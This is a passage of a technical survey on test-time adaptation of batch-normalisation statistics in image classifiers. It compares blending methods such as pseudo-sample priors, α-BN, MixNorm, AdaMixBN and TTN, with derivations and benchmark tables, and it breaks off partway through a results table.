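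A batch of 64 with N = 128 gives 61.7%, slightly better than full replacement with all 50,000 images, and a batch of 256 with N = 256 gives about 61.3%. These figures slightly overstate the blend's benefit because they are the lowest values on the test corruptions themselves. The best N also rises with the batch size for an AugMix network.

Schneider and colleagues mention that one can also deal with small batches by keeping a running average of the test statistics as images arrive. This closely matched full adaptation even with one image at a time, but it relies on the corruption staying the same or changing slowly enough for the average to follow.

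### Bounding the error of a blend

The training statistics are precise, but they describe the wrong data. The test-batch statistics describe the right data, but imprecisely. Proposition 1 in Schneider and colleagues puts this trade-off into a formula for a single channel. Its measure of error is the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two normal distributions is

W² = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

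The proposition compares the blended statistics with the true statistics of the corrupted data. From here to the end of the next subsection, μ_test and σ_test stand for those true values, which a batch can only estimate. The model assumes that the channel's activations follow a normal distribution and that a batch supplies n independent draws from it. W² then varies from batch to batch, and its expected value lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U:

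L = (σ_test − √(w·σ²_train + (n − 1)/(N + n)·σ²_test))² + w²·(μ_test − μ_train)² + n·σ²_test/(N + n)²

U = L + (n − 1)·σ⁵_test/(2(N + n)²) · (w·σ²_train + χ²·σ²_test/(N + n))^(−3/2)

Each part has its own meaning:

- (σ_test − √…)² is the error in the standard deviation. The expression under the root is the average blended variance. It contains n − 1 instead of n because a variance measured around the batch's own mean comes out slightly too small.
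- w²·(μ_test − μ_train)² is the bias from the training mean. It grows with N, and as N goes to infinity it becomes the full squared distance between the two means.
- n·σ²_test/(N + n)² is the noise from the batch mean. The mean of n draws has variance σ²_test/n, and the blend multiplies this by the square of the batch's share, n/(N + n). It shrinks as N grows.
- The amount that U adds to L comes from noise in the measured variance. The expected value of the blended standard deviation involves the average of a square root, for which there is no simple formula. Jensen's inequality limits it on one side and gives L. A bound on how far Jensen's inequality can be off gives U.

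Here χ² is a low quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It excludes the rare batches whose measured variance is exceptionally small, so U holds only at a chosen confidence level.

For a channel with both standard deviations equal to 1, a mean shift of 0.25 and a batch of 8, using the training statistics alone gives W² = 0.0625. Replacing them entirely with the batch's statistics is worse, with a lower bound of 0.129. Blending the two with N = 16 gives an expected W² between 0.042 and 0.052 at the 95% level, which is lower than both.

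Both bounds go to zero as n goes to infinity, because a very large batch estimates the true test statistics accurately and outweighs any fixed N. If there is no shift and N = 0, L is about σ²_test/n, which is pure sampling noise. Full replacement therefore adds error on clean images, especially with small batches.

Schneider and colleagues plotted the bounds for various sizes of shift. The curves had the same general shape as their measured errors, usually with the lowest point at a small N. They treat this similarity as qualitative support. The comparison assumes a linear relationship between W² and classification error, which their data suggested for common corruptions.

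### The best N for the mean alone

Proposition 1 does not give the best N directly, but a simpler case does. Ignore the standard deviation and consider only the mean. Let δ = μ_test − μ_train be the shift and σ the standard deviation of the test activations. If the batch mean misses the true test mean by e, the blended mean misses it by

(n·e − N·δ)/(N + n)

On average e is zero, and its variance is σ²/n. Squaring and averaging gives the expected squared error:

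(N²δ² + nσ²)/(N + n)²

These are the bias and noise terms of L. The derivative with respect to N is 2n(Nδ² − σ²)/(N + n)³, which is negative for small N and positive for large N. The error is therefore lowest at

N = σ²/δ²

N does not depend on the batch size, so a shift of 0.25 standard deviations gives N = 16 whether the batch holds one image or a hundred. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations gives N = 4. The recommended range for N, 8 to 128, corresponds to shifts between about 0.35 and 0.09 standard deviations.

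At this N the squared error is σ²/(N + n), the same as from averaging N + n test images. So in this simple case the name "pseudo-sample size" is literally true, because the training mean is worth N extra images from the test data. This number falls as the shift grows.

This is a simplification, and it leaves out a good deal:

- It ignores the variance, which the layer also has to estimate.
- It treats each image as one draw. A convolutional layer gets a whole grid of related values from each image, so σ² should really be the variance between the means of different images.
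- It covers one channel. Channels differ in δ, and hence in their best N, which is a reason to learn a separate weight for each, as Lim and colleagues did when they later compared TTN with this method.
- It looks at one layer, although blending in early layers changes the activations that later layers measure.
- It minimises the error in a statistic, which is not the same as minimising wrong labels.

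A single image helped ResNet-50 much more than the formula predicts. With δ = σ/4 and N = 16, adding one image to the training mean reduces the squared error only from 0.0625σ² to 0.059σ². Yet one image gave ResNet-50 more than a third of the improvement it got from 50,000.

Second, the best N rises from 16 for a single image to 128 for a batch of 64, while the weight w stays at two thirds for batches of 16 to 64. If N stayed at 16, w would drop to 0.2 at n = 64, and the mCE would be 1.1 points higher than with N = 128. Sampling noise does not explain this gap well, because a batch of 64 already gives fairly accurate statistics. The network seems to do better with statistics between the training and test values, even when the test statistics are accurate. One possible reason is that some corruptions flatten the useful signal in a channel, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation then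 amplifies the remaining noise.

Results from *SPeaR* (2026), an adaptation method that also blends the two sets of statistics, point further in this direction. The paper tested weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and an equal blend gave the lowest error at batch sizes of 4, 16, 64 and 256. A constant N of 16 would have given the training statistics weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.06 at those sizes.

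The equal blend is not the best choice for every network. With batches of 4, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 74.7% at equal weights and 67.5% at w = 0.8. *SPeaR* also updates parameters as it goes, which may change how much the network depends on the blend. A fixed N and a fixed w are therefore both rules of thumb, and anyone with labelled corrupted images would do better to test a few values at the batch size they expect to use. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) still uses a version of the idea that a prior is worth a certain number of observations, in a schedule that changes over time.

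### Little or no shift

Schneider and colleagues also tried test-time statistics on other datasets, with N = 0 throughout, so the training statistics were fully replaced. The failures therefore happened under full replacement, and using the training statistics as a prior would have made some of them less severe.

On clean ImageNet, full replacement never beat the training statistics. It lost accuracy with small batches and caught up only as the batches grew. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a new test set whose creators imitated the way the original was collected. Models score lower on it, but Schneider and colleagues found no systematic shift for new statistics to correct. The loss can be sizeable: Nado and colleagues measured a fall from 62.02% to 58.32% on ImageNet-V2. (The network's stated confidence did come closer to its actual accuracy, with the average gap narrowing from 8.5 to 6.5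 points.)

Some corrupted images are nearly clean, and full replacement can reduce accuracy on them too. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) covers all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Full replacement with batches of 200 raised accuracy by 12.17 points on average, with gains of 25.9 points for noise but only 4.6 for weather effects. It reduced accuracy in a few mild conditions: the three lowest severities of brightness, light fog, and the mildest contrast and defocus changes. In these conditions, the unadapted network already got about 90% or more right.

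A prior limits the error that test-time statistics add when there is no shift. In that case, the mean-only formula gives a squared error of nσ²/(N + n)². For one image, that is σ² with full replacement (N = 0) and σ²/289 with N = 16. The blend still cannot beat the training statistics on clean images, but it can keep the added error small, which is useful when nobody knows in advance whether the next batch will be clean.

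### The wrong kind of shift

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs, selected because a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics left the error rate above 99%. Nado and colleagues used DenseNet-121 instead, and its accuracy rose from 1.80% to 1.87%. The method probably fails here because of the features the networks have learned. If a network recognises an object by its usual background, rescaling its channels will not help when that background is missing.

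ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. Fully replacing the training statistics with test-time statistics cut the error rate only from 78.2% to 76.0%, and required batches of more than 64 images to do so. Each image differs from ImageNet in its own way, so a batch has no common shift that one mean and one variance could describe.

To test this explanation, Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed different corruptions and severities. Full replacement had worked well on the same kind of images before, but now the error rate barely moved, from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues, however, found that even with 19 kinds of corruption mixed together, full replacement gave better-calibrated predictions than the training statistics, although it did worse than on unmixed batches. Larger batches only partly solve the problem. *Adapt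 in the Wild* (2025) mixed 15 corruptions and adapted a ResNet-50 with TENT. Accuracy generally rose with batch size but stayed below what TENT achieved on each corruption separately.

ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, is an encouraging exception. Fully replacing the training statistics reduced ResNet-50's error rate from 63.8% to 59.9% with batches of more than 32 images, even though the shift does not come from camera faults or weather. Renditions evidently have enough in common for the new statistics to capture part of their difference from the training images.

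### Networks without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation exposes a network to stale statistics, so one option is to avoid it. Schneider and colleagues trained some ResNet-50 networks with group normalisation and others with Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that a network can train without normalisation layers. The table shows mCE for ordinary ImageNet-C and error rates for the rest, and lower is better for both measures.

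| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, training statistics | 76.7 | 61.1 | 78.2 | 63.8 |
| Batch normalisation, full replacement | 62.2 | 60.9 | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Group normalisation | 72.4 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 56.8 | 71.5 | 65.0 |

Full replacement does clearly better than networks without batch normalisation when every image in a batch has the same corruption, and slightly better on ImageNet-R. On ObjectNet and the shuffled corruptions, the networks without batch normalisation do better by several points. The choice depends on whether the test images arrive in groups with a common problem. Full replacement also does better in deeper networks on ordinary ImageNet-C. For ResNet-152, the mCE was 58.0% with full replacement, 65.4% with group normalisation and 67.6% with Fixup.

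Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation is not the root of the problem. Corruption also shifts the internal signals of the other networks, where it is harder to correct because they absorb the shift in their ordinary weights, whereas batch normalisation keeps the relevant numbers in one place.

### Very large training sets

The gains also disappeared in networks trained on far more images. With new statistics, a ResNeXt-101 (a larger relative of ResNet-50) trained only on ImageNet improved from 66.6% to 56.7% mCE. The same design, trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images, scored 51.7% without new statistics and 51.6% with them. A bigger version got worse, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues likewise found that fully replacing the training statistics hurt a Noisy Student network trained with 300 million extra images.

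Both groups suspect that such large collections already contain blurred, dark and badly compressed photographs, so the stored statistics need less correction. The amount of data may not be the only cause. Among SimCLRv2 networks, which learn first from unlabelled pictures, the benefit shrank with depth. The ResNet-50 version improved by 4.4 points, while the ResNet-152 version lost 0.5.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* that these networks could still be improved. They tuned the scales γ and shifts β of the ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures, using the network's own predictions as labels, and the mCE fell from 51.7% to 40.9%. Corruption had still been reducing the network's accuracy, and replacing means and variances was not enough to restore it.

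### How the scores have aged

In 2021, Rusak and colleagues improved on the 2020 scores, using self-learning to reduce the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 50.5% and that of a much larger network to 22.0%. *DINOv3* (2025), a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, did better without adapting at all. It scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C with only a simple classifier trained on top of its fixed features. It also correctly classified 86.9% of ImageNet-A and 79.0% of ObjectNet, the two datasets on which updating the normalisation statistics had helped little.

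Fully replacing the training statistics with test-time statistics remains a standard first step for batch-normalised networks. Maharana and colleagues describe batches of 200 as a common choice on the CIFAR benchmarks, which is large enough to do without the training statistics. Blending also has other uses, including defending against malicious images.

Replacing training statistics with test-time ones also accounts for much of the gain from more elaborate methods. On CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured an average gain of 13.29 points for TENT and 12.17 for full replacement alone. On ImageNet-C the share is smaller but still more than half. Rusak and colleagues found that full replacement lowered ResNet-50's error from 76.7% to 62.2%, while TENT lowered it to 53.5%.

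## One weight for every layer or one computed from each batch: α-BN, MixNorm and AdaMixBN

Schneider and colleagues reduce w, the weight on the training statistics, as the test batch grows. Three later methods set the weight differently, also without learning it. α-BN uses the same constant in every layer. MixNorm gives a constant weight to the statistics of the image being classified and the rest to a running estimate. AdaMixBN computes a weight for each layer from the current batch.

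All three papers also cover shifts other than noise and blur. The MixNorm paper includes a test on handwritten digits with a network trained on house numbers. The α-BN and AdaMixBN papers concentrate on changes of style or source, such as from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches. Researchers usually test robustness to these changes by training on all but one kind of picture, or domain, and testing on the one left out.

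### The case against full replacement

In *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, You, Li and Zhao (2021) found that full replacement reduced accuracy on three such collections. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Office-Home and DomainNet mix styles such as clip art and real pictures. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy in percent, averaged over the left-out domains.

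| Statistics | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training statistics | 77.2 | 85.3 | 66.5 | 40.9 |
| Full replacement | 57.9 | 83.7 | 63.9 | not reported |
| α-BN, w = 0.9 | 77.8 | 87.9 | 68.4 | 41.0 |

Full replacement still did worse on Office-Home with batches of 200, so noisy estimates from small batches cannot be the whole explanation. You et al. argue that the network fitted its parameters, including the learned scale γ and shift β, to signals normalised with the training statistics. Replacing those statistics removes some of the difference between domains, but the parameters no longer match the signals they receive, and the classes become harder to tell apart.

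They trained a new classifier, with labels, on the network's features for the left-out domain, and it made fewer errors after full replacement on every task. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, however, each class formed a wider cluster. The new classifier's results suggest that the features keep the information about classes but are mismatched with the old classifier. The main evidence for the stronger claim, that class structure is damaged, is the plot.

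The argument also has a gap. During training, a batch-normalisation layer normally uses the statistics of the current batch, so γ and β are learned from signals with mean zero and variance one. Full replacement produces signals with the same mean and variance, so a mismatch must have some other cause. The test batch might contain a different mix of objects, or the network might have been fine-tuned with its stored statistics frozen, so that its weights were last adjusted using those statistics rather than batch statistics.

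*DomainAdaptor* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AdaMixBN, also used a ResNet-50 but reported much less harm from full replacement. Full replacement lowered the score on VLCS by 6.0 points, compared with 19.3 for You and colleagues, and raised it on PACS by 0.9. Training details may explain why the two papers differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network tolerates new statistics better if its statistics varied a lot during training. They measured a variance of 1.08 on PACS and only 0.05 on VLCS.

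### One constant: α-BN

α-BN sets w to 0.9 for classification and 0.7 for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. As printed, its formula averages standard deviations instead of variances. With σ_train = 1, σ_test = 3 and w = 0.9, that gives a variance of 1.44, where the plain average gives 1.80.

The gains in classification are modest and uneven. On VLCS, accuracy rose in only one of the four domains, from 63.4% to 67.7%, and fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points in the others. On Office-Home, accuracy rose in all four domains, and each gain was statistically significant.

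Segmentation improved much more. Scores here are mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes. A network trained on scenes from the video game GTA5 scored 28.4 on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, and α-BN raised this to 43.9. A competing method that changes how the network trains reached 36.6. Over seven such tasks, α-BN raised the average from 28.7 to 38.0 and took about 16 milliseconds per image. Scores still fell for some classes. When the network had trained on two synthetic datasets, its score for people in one set of real street scenes fell from 51.8 to 39.9, although its average over all classes rose by 10.7 points.

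You et al. chose 0.7 from a sweep over four segmentation tasks, and four of their seven reported results come from those same tasks. They describe 0.9 as robust for classification but do not show a sweep. The gains therefore probably include some benefit from tuning on the test domains, though a 15-point improvement is too large to dismiss for that reason. On corrupted images, they report α-BN only in combination with further training, so its own effect there is unclear. Its effect on accuracy in the original domain is also unclear.

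### Single images and mixed streams: MixNorm

A constant weight still leaves open where the test statistics should come from when images arrive one at a time. Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021), in *MixNorm*, combine two sources. For each image, every layer does the following:

1. It updates a *global* mean and variance, which start as the training statistics. The image's own values get a small share τ, typically 0.001, and the previous global values keep the rest.
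2. It computes a *local* mean and variance from the image together with one randomly cropped and flipped copy. More copies did not help.
3. It normalises both versions with (1 − m) parts global and m parts local statistics, where m is a constant between 0.01 and 0.2 on the corruption benchmarks.

The network then predicts a label from the original image only.

The training statistics fade as the stream goes on. After t images their weight is

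w = (1 − m)(1 − τ)^t

With τ = 0.001, the weight on the training statistics halves about every 700 images. It averages only about a tenth over a stream of 10,000 CIFAR images, so MixNorm mostly uses a running average of the test data. But for mixed corruptions on ImageNet-C, Hu and colleagues used τ = 0.000001 and m = 0.05. The weight drops only from 0.95 to about 0.90 over 50,000 images, so the method is almost a constant blend, with nearly the same weight as α-BN.

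The MixNormBN variant computes the global update from the whole batch and sets τ to τ_max·10^(−3/B) for a batch of B images. With τ_max = 0.75, the new batch's weight is less than 0.001 for one image and 0.72 for 200. The table compares error rates (%) at severity 5 with those of TENT, which combines full replacement with tuning of γ and β, on streams with one kind of corruption and streams that mix all 15. MixNormBN also tunes γ and β, but the MixNorm rows leave them unchanged.

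| Stream and method | B = 1 | 5 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one kind: TENT | 90.0 | 29.2 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, one kind: MixNorm | 21.8 | 21.6 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, one kind: MixNormBN | 22.3 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mixed: TENT | 89.7 | 39.4 | 35.2 | 32.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mixed: MixNorm | 31.9 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mixed: MixNormBN | 32.0 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 30.9 |
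| ImageNet-C, one kind: TENT | 99.9 | 81.1 | 69.9 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet-C, one kind: MixNorm | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet-C, one kind: MixNormBN | 74.0 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed: TENT | 99.9 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed: MixNorm | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed: MixNormBN | 88.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 82.8 |

MixNorm's error hardly depends on batch size because it treats each image separately. On single images it is far more accurate than TENT, which does no better than guessing. With large batches of a single corruption, TENT and MixNormBN are more accurate than MixNorm. On mixed ImageNet-C, MixNorm improves only slightly on an unadapted ResNet-50, which has an error rate of about 82% at this severity, and MixNormBN does no better than the unadapted network.

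Hu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on mixed CIFAR-10-C. Fixed training statistics gave an error rate of 50.5%, and updating them over the stream cut it to 38.5%. Adding local statistics with m = 0.2 cut it further, to 32.0%. Local statistics alone gave 68.7%. The comparison omits fixed training statistics blended with local ones, so it doesn't show how much the running estimate adds to a simple constant blend.

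### A weight computed from the batch: AdaMixBN

AdaMixBN gives the training statistics more weight when they are close to the batch's, judged against how much the images in the batch differ from one another. Its distance between two sets of statistics covers all the channels of a layer:

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖

Let D be the distance from the training statistics to the batch statistics. For image i, let a_i be the distance from its own statistics to those of the batch, and b_i the distance to the training statistics. For a batch of n images,

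w = 1 − (1/n) Σ D/(a_i + b_i)

The direct distance D cannot exceed the detour a_i + b_i through an image, so w lies between 0 and 1. With D = 1, w is 0.41 if a typical image is close to its batch (a = 0.5, b = 1.2) and 0.76 if the images are scattered (a = 2, b = 2.2). Zhang and colleagues use this comparison to avoid setting a threshold for what counts as a large shift.

On PACS, the computed weight rose with depth in all four domains, whereas a single constant would be the same at every layer. Zhang and colleagues take the rise to mean that early layers respond more to style, which changes between domains, while later layers carry information that transfers better.

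The formula fails for a single image. The image's statistics are then the batch statistics, so a = 0, b = D and w = 0, which gives full replacement in the situation where it works worst. Zhang and colleagues tested batches of four or more. With four images from PACS, full replacement reached 68.4%, compared with 79.4% for the unadapted network, while AdaMixBN stayed above 79.4%.

### Why fine-tuning breaks a blend

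Many adaptation methods also tune γ and β on the test batch, which can greatly reduce accuracy when the statistics are blended. On PACS, tuning lowered AdaMixBN's accuracy from 83.4% to 65.0%. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 17.4% with training statistics alone, but rose from 80.5% to 82.0% when test-batch statistics fully replaced them.

The cause is that the parameters are new while the statistics are old, which is the opposite of the mismatch You and colleagues describe. Suppose an update doubles γ and β in one layer. The inputs to the next normalisation layer then roughly double too. That layer's test-batch statistics are computed from the new inputs, so they also double and cancel the change, but its training statistics still reflect the old inputs. The larger w is, the more of the change remains uncorrected, and the error carries on through the network.

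Zhang and colleagues remove the mismatch by rewriting the blend as full replacement with a different scale and shift. Write s for the blended standard deviation, √(w·σ²_train + (1 − w)·σ²_test). The distance of an activation x from the blended mean splits into two parts:

x − μ_blend = (x − μ_test) + w(μ_test − μ_train)

Dividing by s, multiplying by γ and adding β then gives

y = γ′(x − μ_test)/σ_test + β′

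where γ′ = γ·σ_test/s and β′ = β + γ·w(μ_test − μ_train)/s. (The paper prints an extra "+ β" in the formula for γ′, which its own derivation does not produce.)

The output is the same at first. In the earlier example, with means of 0 and 2, both variances 1 and w = 0.5, an unscaled layer gets γ′ = 1 and β′ = 1, so an activation of 2 still becomes 1. The output differs during tuning, because the training statistics only help to set the starting values of γ′ and β′, while every layer recomputes the statistics of its inputs. Because γ′ and β′ depend on the batch, the method makes one update, predicts the labels and discards the changes before the next batch.

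By this identity, blending is equivalent to full replacement with a corrected scale and shift. The argument against full replacement with the original γ and β is that it omits this correction.

The table shows accuracy on PACS, in percent, for several fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues' tuning objective softens the network's predictions so that confidently classified images also produce sizeable updates.

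| Training weight w | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, no tuning | 80.9 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Tuned with training statistics in the blend | 83.1 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 48.4 | 22.8 |
| Tuned after moving them into γ′ and β′ | 83.3 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 82.5 |

The damage depends on how far tuning moves the parameters. With a standard objective that makes smaller updates, accuracy at w = 0.9 barely changed. You et al. also tuned γ and β on top of their constant blend, and accuracy on PACS rose from 87.9% to 89.4%. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* argues that a fixed blend dominated by training statistics becomes too conservative once γ and β have adapted, so its method lowers w as the stream goes on.

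### Computed weights against constants

Zhang and colleagues compared AdaMixBN against fixed weights, using a ResNet-18 and no tuning. MiniDomainNet is a smaller version of DomainNet. The average column is the mean of the four accuracies in each row.

| Weight | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | MiniDomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training statistics) | 79.44 | 75.77 | 64.61 | 65.12 | 71.24 |
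| 0 (full replacement) | 80.44 | 69.44 | 63.38 | 64.20 | 69.37 |
| 0.7 | 83.64 | 75.04 | 65.20 | 66.03 | 72.48 |
| 0.8 | 83.42 | 75.86 | 65.35 | 66.21 | 72.71 |
| 0.9 | 82.35 | 76.33 | 65.24 | 66.11 | 72.51 |
| Computed (AdaMixBN) | 83.43 | 76.62 | 65.08 | 65.98 | 72.78 |

The best constant weight scores 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the computed weight on three of the four collections and 0.3 points lower on VLCS. Using 0.8 throughout averages only 0.07 points less than AdaMixBN. These differences mean little, since AdaMixBN's own results varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs. Almost all of the improvement comes from simply blending the statistics, with a weight near 0.8.

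This comparison slightly favours the constants, because picking the best one requires labelled results from the test domains. AdaMixBN gets about the same accuracy without those labels. But α-BN's 0.9, already published by You and colleagues, averages only 0.27 points less, so even a constant taken from another paper does nearly as well here. You and colleagues worked with three of the same collections, however, which weakens this evidence.

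Zhang and colleagues also swapped the two shares, using 1 − w in place of w, which lowered the average to 69.66%. They take this as support for their distance measure. However, swapping the shares of a constant blend does similar harm. On PACS, going from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers accuracy from 83.6% to 82.0%. The test shows that the training statistics should have the larger share, but not that it needs to change from batch to batch.

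MixNorm's mixing share m is also a constant, so MixNorm does not settle the question either. Hu and colleagues say they chose their settings for the corruption benchmarks on Gaussian noise at severity 5, one of the 15 corruptions they report. The best m ranged from 0.01 to 0.2, depending on the dataset and on whether the stream was single or mixed. For their other datasets, they had no separate tuning data and reported the best setting for each.

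A computed weight should help more when the size of the shift changes over time. Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, tested this on driving scenes in chronological order, in batches of 10. Before smoothing over time, their training weight is e^(−kD), where D measures how far the current batch's statistics are from the previous blend. The unadapted network reached 81.3%. A self-training method with full replacement reached 71.1%, and adding the computed weight raised that to 83.8%. This is a large gain, but they compared the computed weight with full replacement, not with a constant weight. They also still had to set the scale k by hand.

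*Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) derives a best weight for the mean that moves towards the test statistics as the batch grows, until they fully replace the training statistics for very large batches. This theory fits poorly with the Office-Home result for batches of 200, and with *SPeaR*, where a constant weight of 0.5 worked best at every batch size.

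For a batch of several images from a new domain, a constant weight of around 0.8 is therefore hard to beat, and AdaMixBN is a reasonable alternative when there are no labelled images to check that weight on. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) avoids choosing a single weight by running the network on a single scan with training statistics, test statistics and several blends of the two, then combining the predictions.

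## A weight learned for each channel: TTN, 2023

Fog or noise may change one channel a great deal and hardly affect another, but a constant weight treats every channel alike, and AdaMixBN computes one weight for a whole layer. TTN (test-time normalization) instead learns a separate training weight w for each channel. Lim and colleagues fit these weights once, after training and before deployment.

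### How TTN learns its weights

The method needs labelled training images. It leaves all the network's own parameters alone, including γ and β, and adjusts only the blend:

1. Take 1,024 training images and make an altered copy of each, with changed or inverted colours or in grey. The copy imitates a distribution shift, but it still shows the same object, so the label still applies.
2. Run both versions through the network with its training statistics and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For every channel, compute the gradients of this loss with respect to γ and β, and measure how similar they are for the two versions.
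3. Turn low similarity into a low starting value for w, so that channels sensitive to the shift rely more on the test batch.
4. Train the weights on batches of altered images, using cross-entropy plus a penalty for moving away from the starting values.

Both versions of an image pass through the same stored statistics, so any difference between their gradients comes from the alteration. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the two gradients, averaged over the images and rescaled so that the lowest value in the network becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With s_γ and s_β for the two rescaled similarities, the starting weight is

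w₀ = 1 − d², where d = 1 − (s_γ + s_β)/2

A channel with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 has d = 0.3 and starts at w₀ = 0.91. If both are 0.2, d = 0.8 and w₀ = 0.36. Squaring d keeps moderately sensitive channels close to the training statistics. Because of the rescaling, w₀ ranks channels against one another and does not measure the size of the shift.

Under the printed formula, the similarity also ignores the size of the gradients. Each channel has a single γ and a single β, so the cosine for one image is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. The average over images therefore measures only how often the signs agree.

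The comparison of gradients comes from SWR, the method in *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2022). SWR retrains the whole network on test data. It compares gradients one layer at a time and penalises changes to layers where the gradients agree, so most learning happens in layers sensitive to the shift. TTN applies the idea to individual channels and to the blend of training and test statistics.

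In the last step, the training objective is

L = cross-entropy + λ·Σ(w − w₀)²

where the sum runs over all channels and λ is 1. On CIFAR, this step takes 30 passes through the training set in batches of 200. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. At test time, each layer computes the test-batch statistics and blends them in, cross term included, with no further training.

### What each step contributes

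Lim and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, averaged over batch sizes of 200, 64, 16, 4, 2 and 1. The starting weights without training gave 15.61%. Training with cross-entropy alone, from random starting weights, gave 14.49%, and the full method gave 13.89%.

The penalty mainly helps small batches. Removing it, while still starting training from w₀, raised the error on single images from 17.99% to 19.27%, but on batches of 200 only from 11.67% to 11.73%. Without the penalty, the weights had adjusted to the batches of 200 used in training, where test-batch statistics are reliable. With the penalty, starting from w₀ or from random values made almost no difference (13.89% and 13.91% error), because the penalty pulls the weights towards w₀ in either case.

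The choice of alterations also mattered little. For the last step, the CIFAR experiments used colour changes, geometric distortions, Gaussian blur, crops and flips, but left out Gaussian noise because it is one of the test corruptions. Colour changes alone gave an error of 11.78% on batches of 200, 0.11 points worse than the full set. The team also tried each of the 15 test corruptions as the training alteration and tested on all 15. Errors tended to be lowest when the two matched, but the average over all pairs was 11.67%, the same as with the full set.

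### Test statistics early, training statistics late

In the CIFAR-10 network, test-batch statistics get most of the weight in the shallow layers, which process the image first, and training statistics get most of it in the deep layers. The learned weight w averages about 0.60 over all channels.

Lim and colleagues suggest, as "one plausible explanation", that shallow layers carry information about style, such as colour and texture, which a shift changes. Deep layers carry information about content, which should stay the same, so their stored statistics still fit. This assumes that the learned weights are close to the best ones. AdaMixBN's weights also rise with depth, although they were not trained to do so.

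*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct support with an experiment that used test-batch statistics up to a chosen layer of a CIFAR-10 network and training statistics after it. Stopping between layers 8 and 15, out of about 30, gave much better accuracy on noisy images than standard inference. When a batch contained only a few classes, it also did much less harm than using test-batch statistics in every layer, and most of the harm came from the later layers. Favouring training statistics in late layers also became part of a defence against malicious images.

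Depth alone does not explain TTN's results, though. Lim and colleagues replaced the learned weights with their average in each layer, which keeps the depth pattern but removes the differences between channels. They also tried using the overall average, 0.60, for every channel. The table shows the percentage error rates on CIFAR-10-C.

| Weights | 200 images | 16 | 4 | 1 | Average over six sizes |
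|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel (TTN) | 11.67 | 12.13 | 13.93 | 17.99 | 13.89 |
| Average for each layer | 12.75 | 13.16 | 14.66 | 18.82 | 14.77 |
| Overall average, w = 0.60 | 12.07 | 13.05 | 16.72 | 21.26 | 15.89 |
| One per layer, trained separately | 13.11 | 13.51 | 14.84 | 18.62 | 14.96 |

The depth pattern without channel differences helps only with small batches, and in batches of 200 images it does worse than a constant weight. Sampling noise may be part of the reason. In this kind of network, the activation grids shrink from 32 × 32 positions in the first layers to 8 × 8 in the last, so each image provides a sixteenth as many values per channel in the deep layers. Relying on training statistics there avoids the noisiest estimates.

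### Corrupted images, by batch size

The main comparison uses a WideResNet-40-2, a convolutional network pretrained with AugMix and therefore already fairly robust. The next table gives its error rates in percent on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. The pseudo-sample method is from Schneider and colleagues, and its w rises from 0.56 for 200 images to 0.94 for one.

| Method | Average | 200 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
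|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inference | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 | 18.27 |
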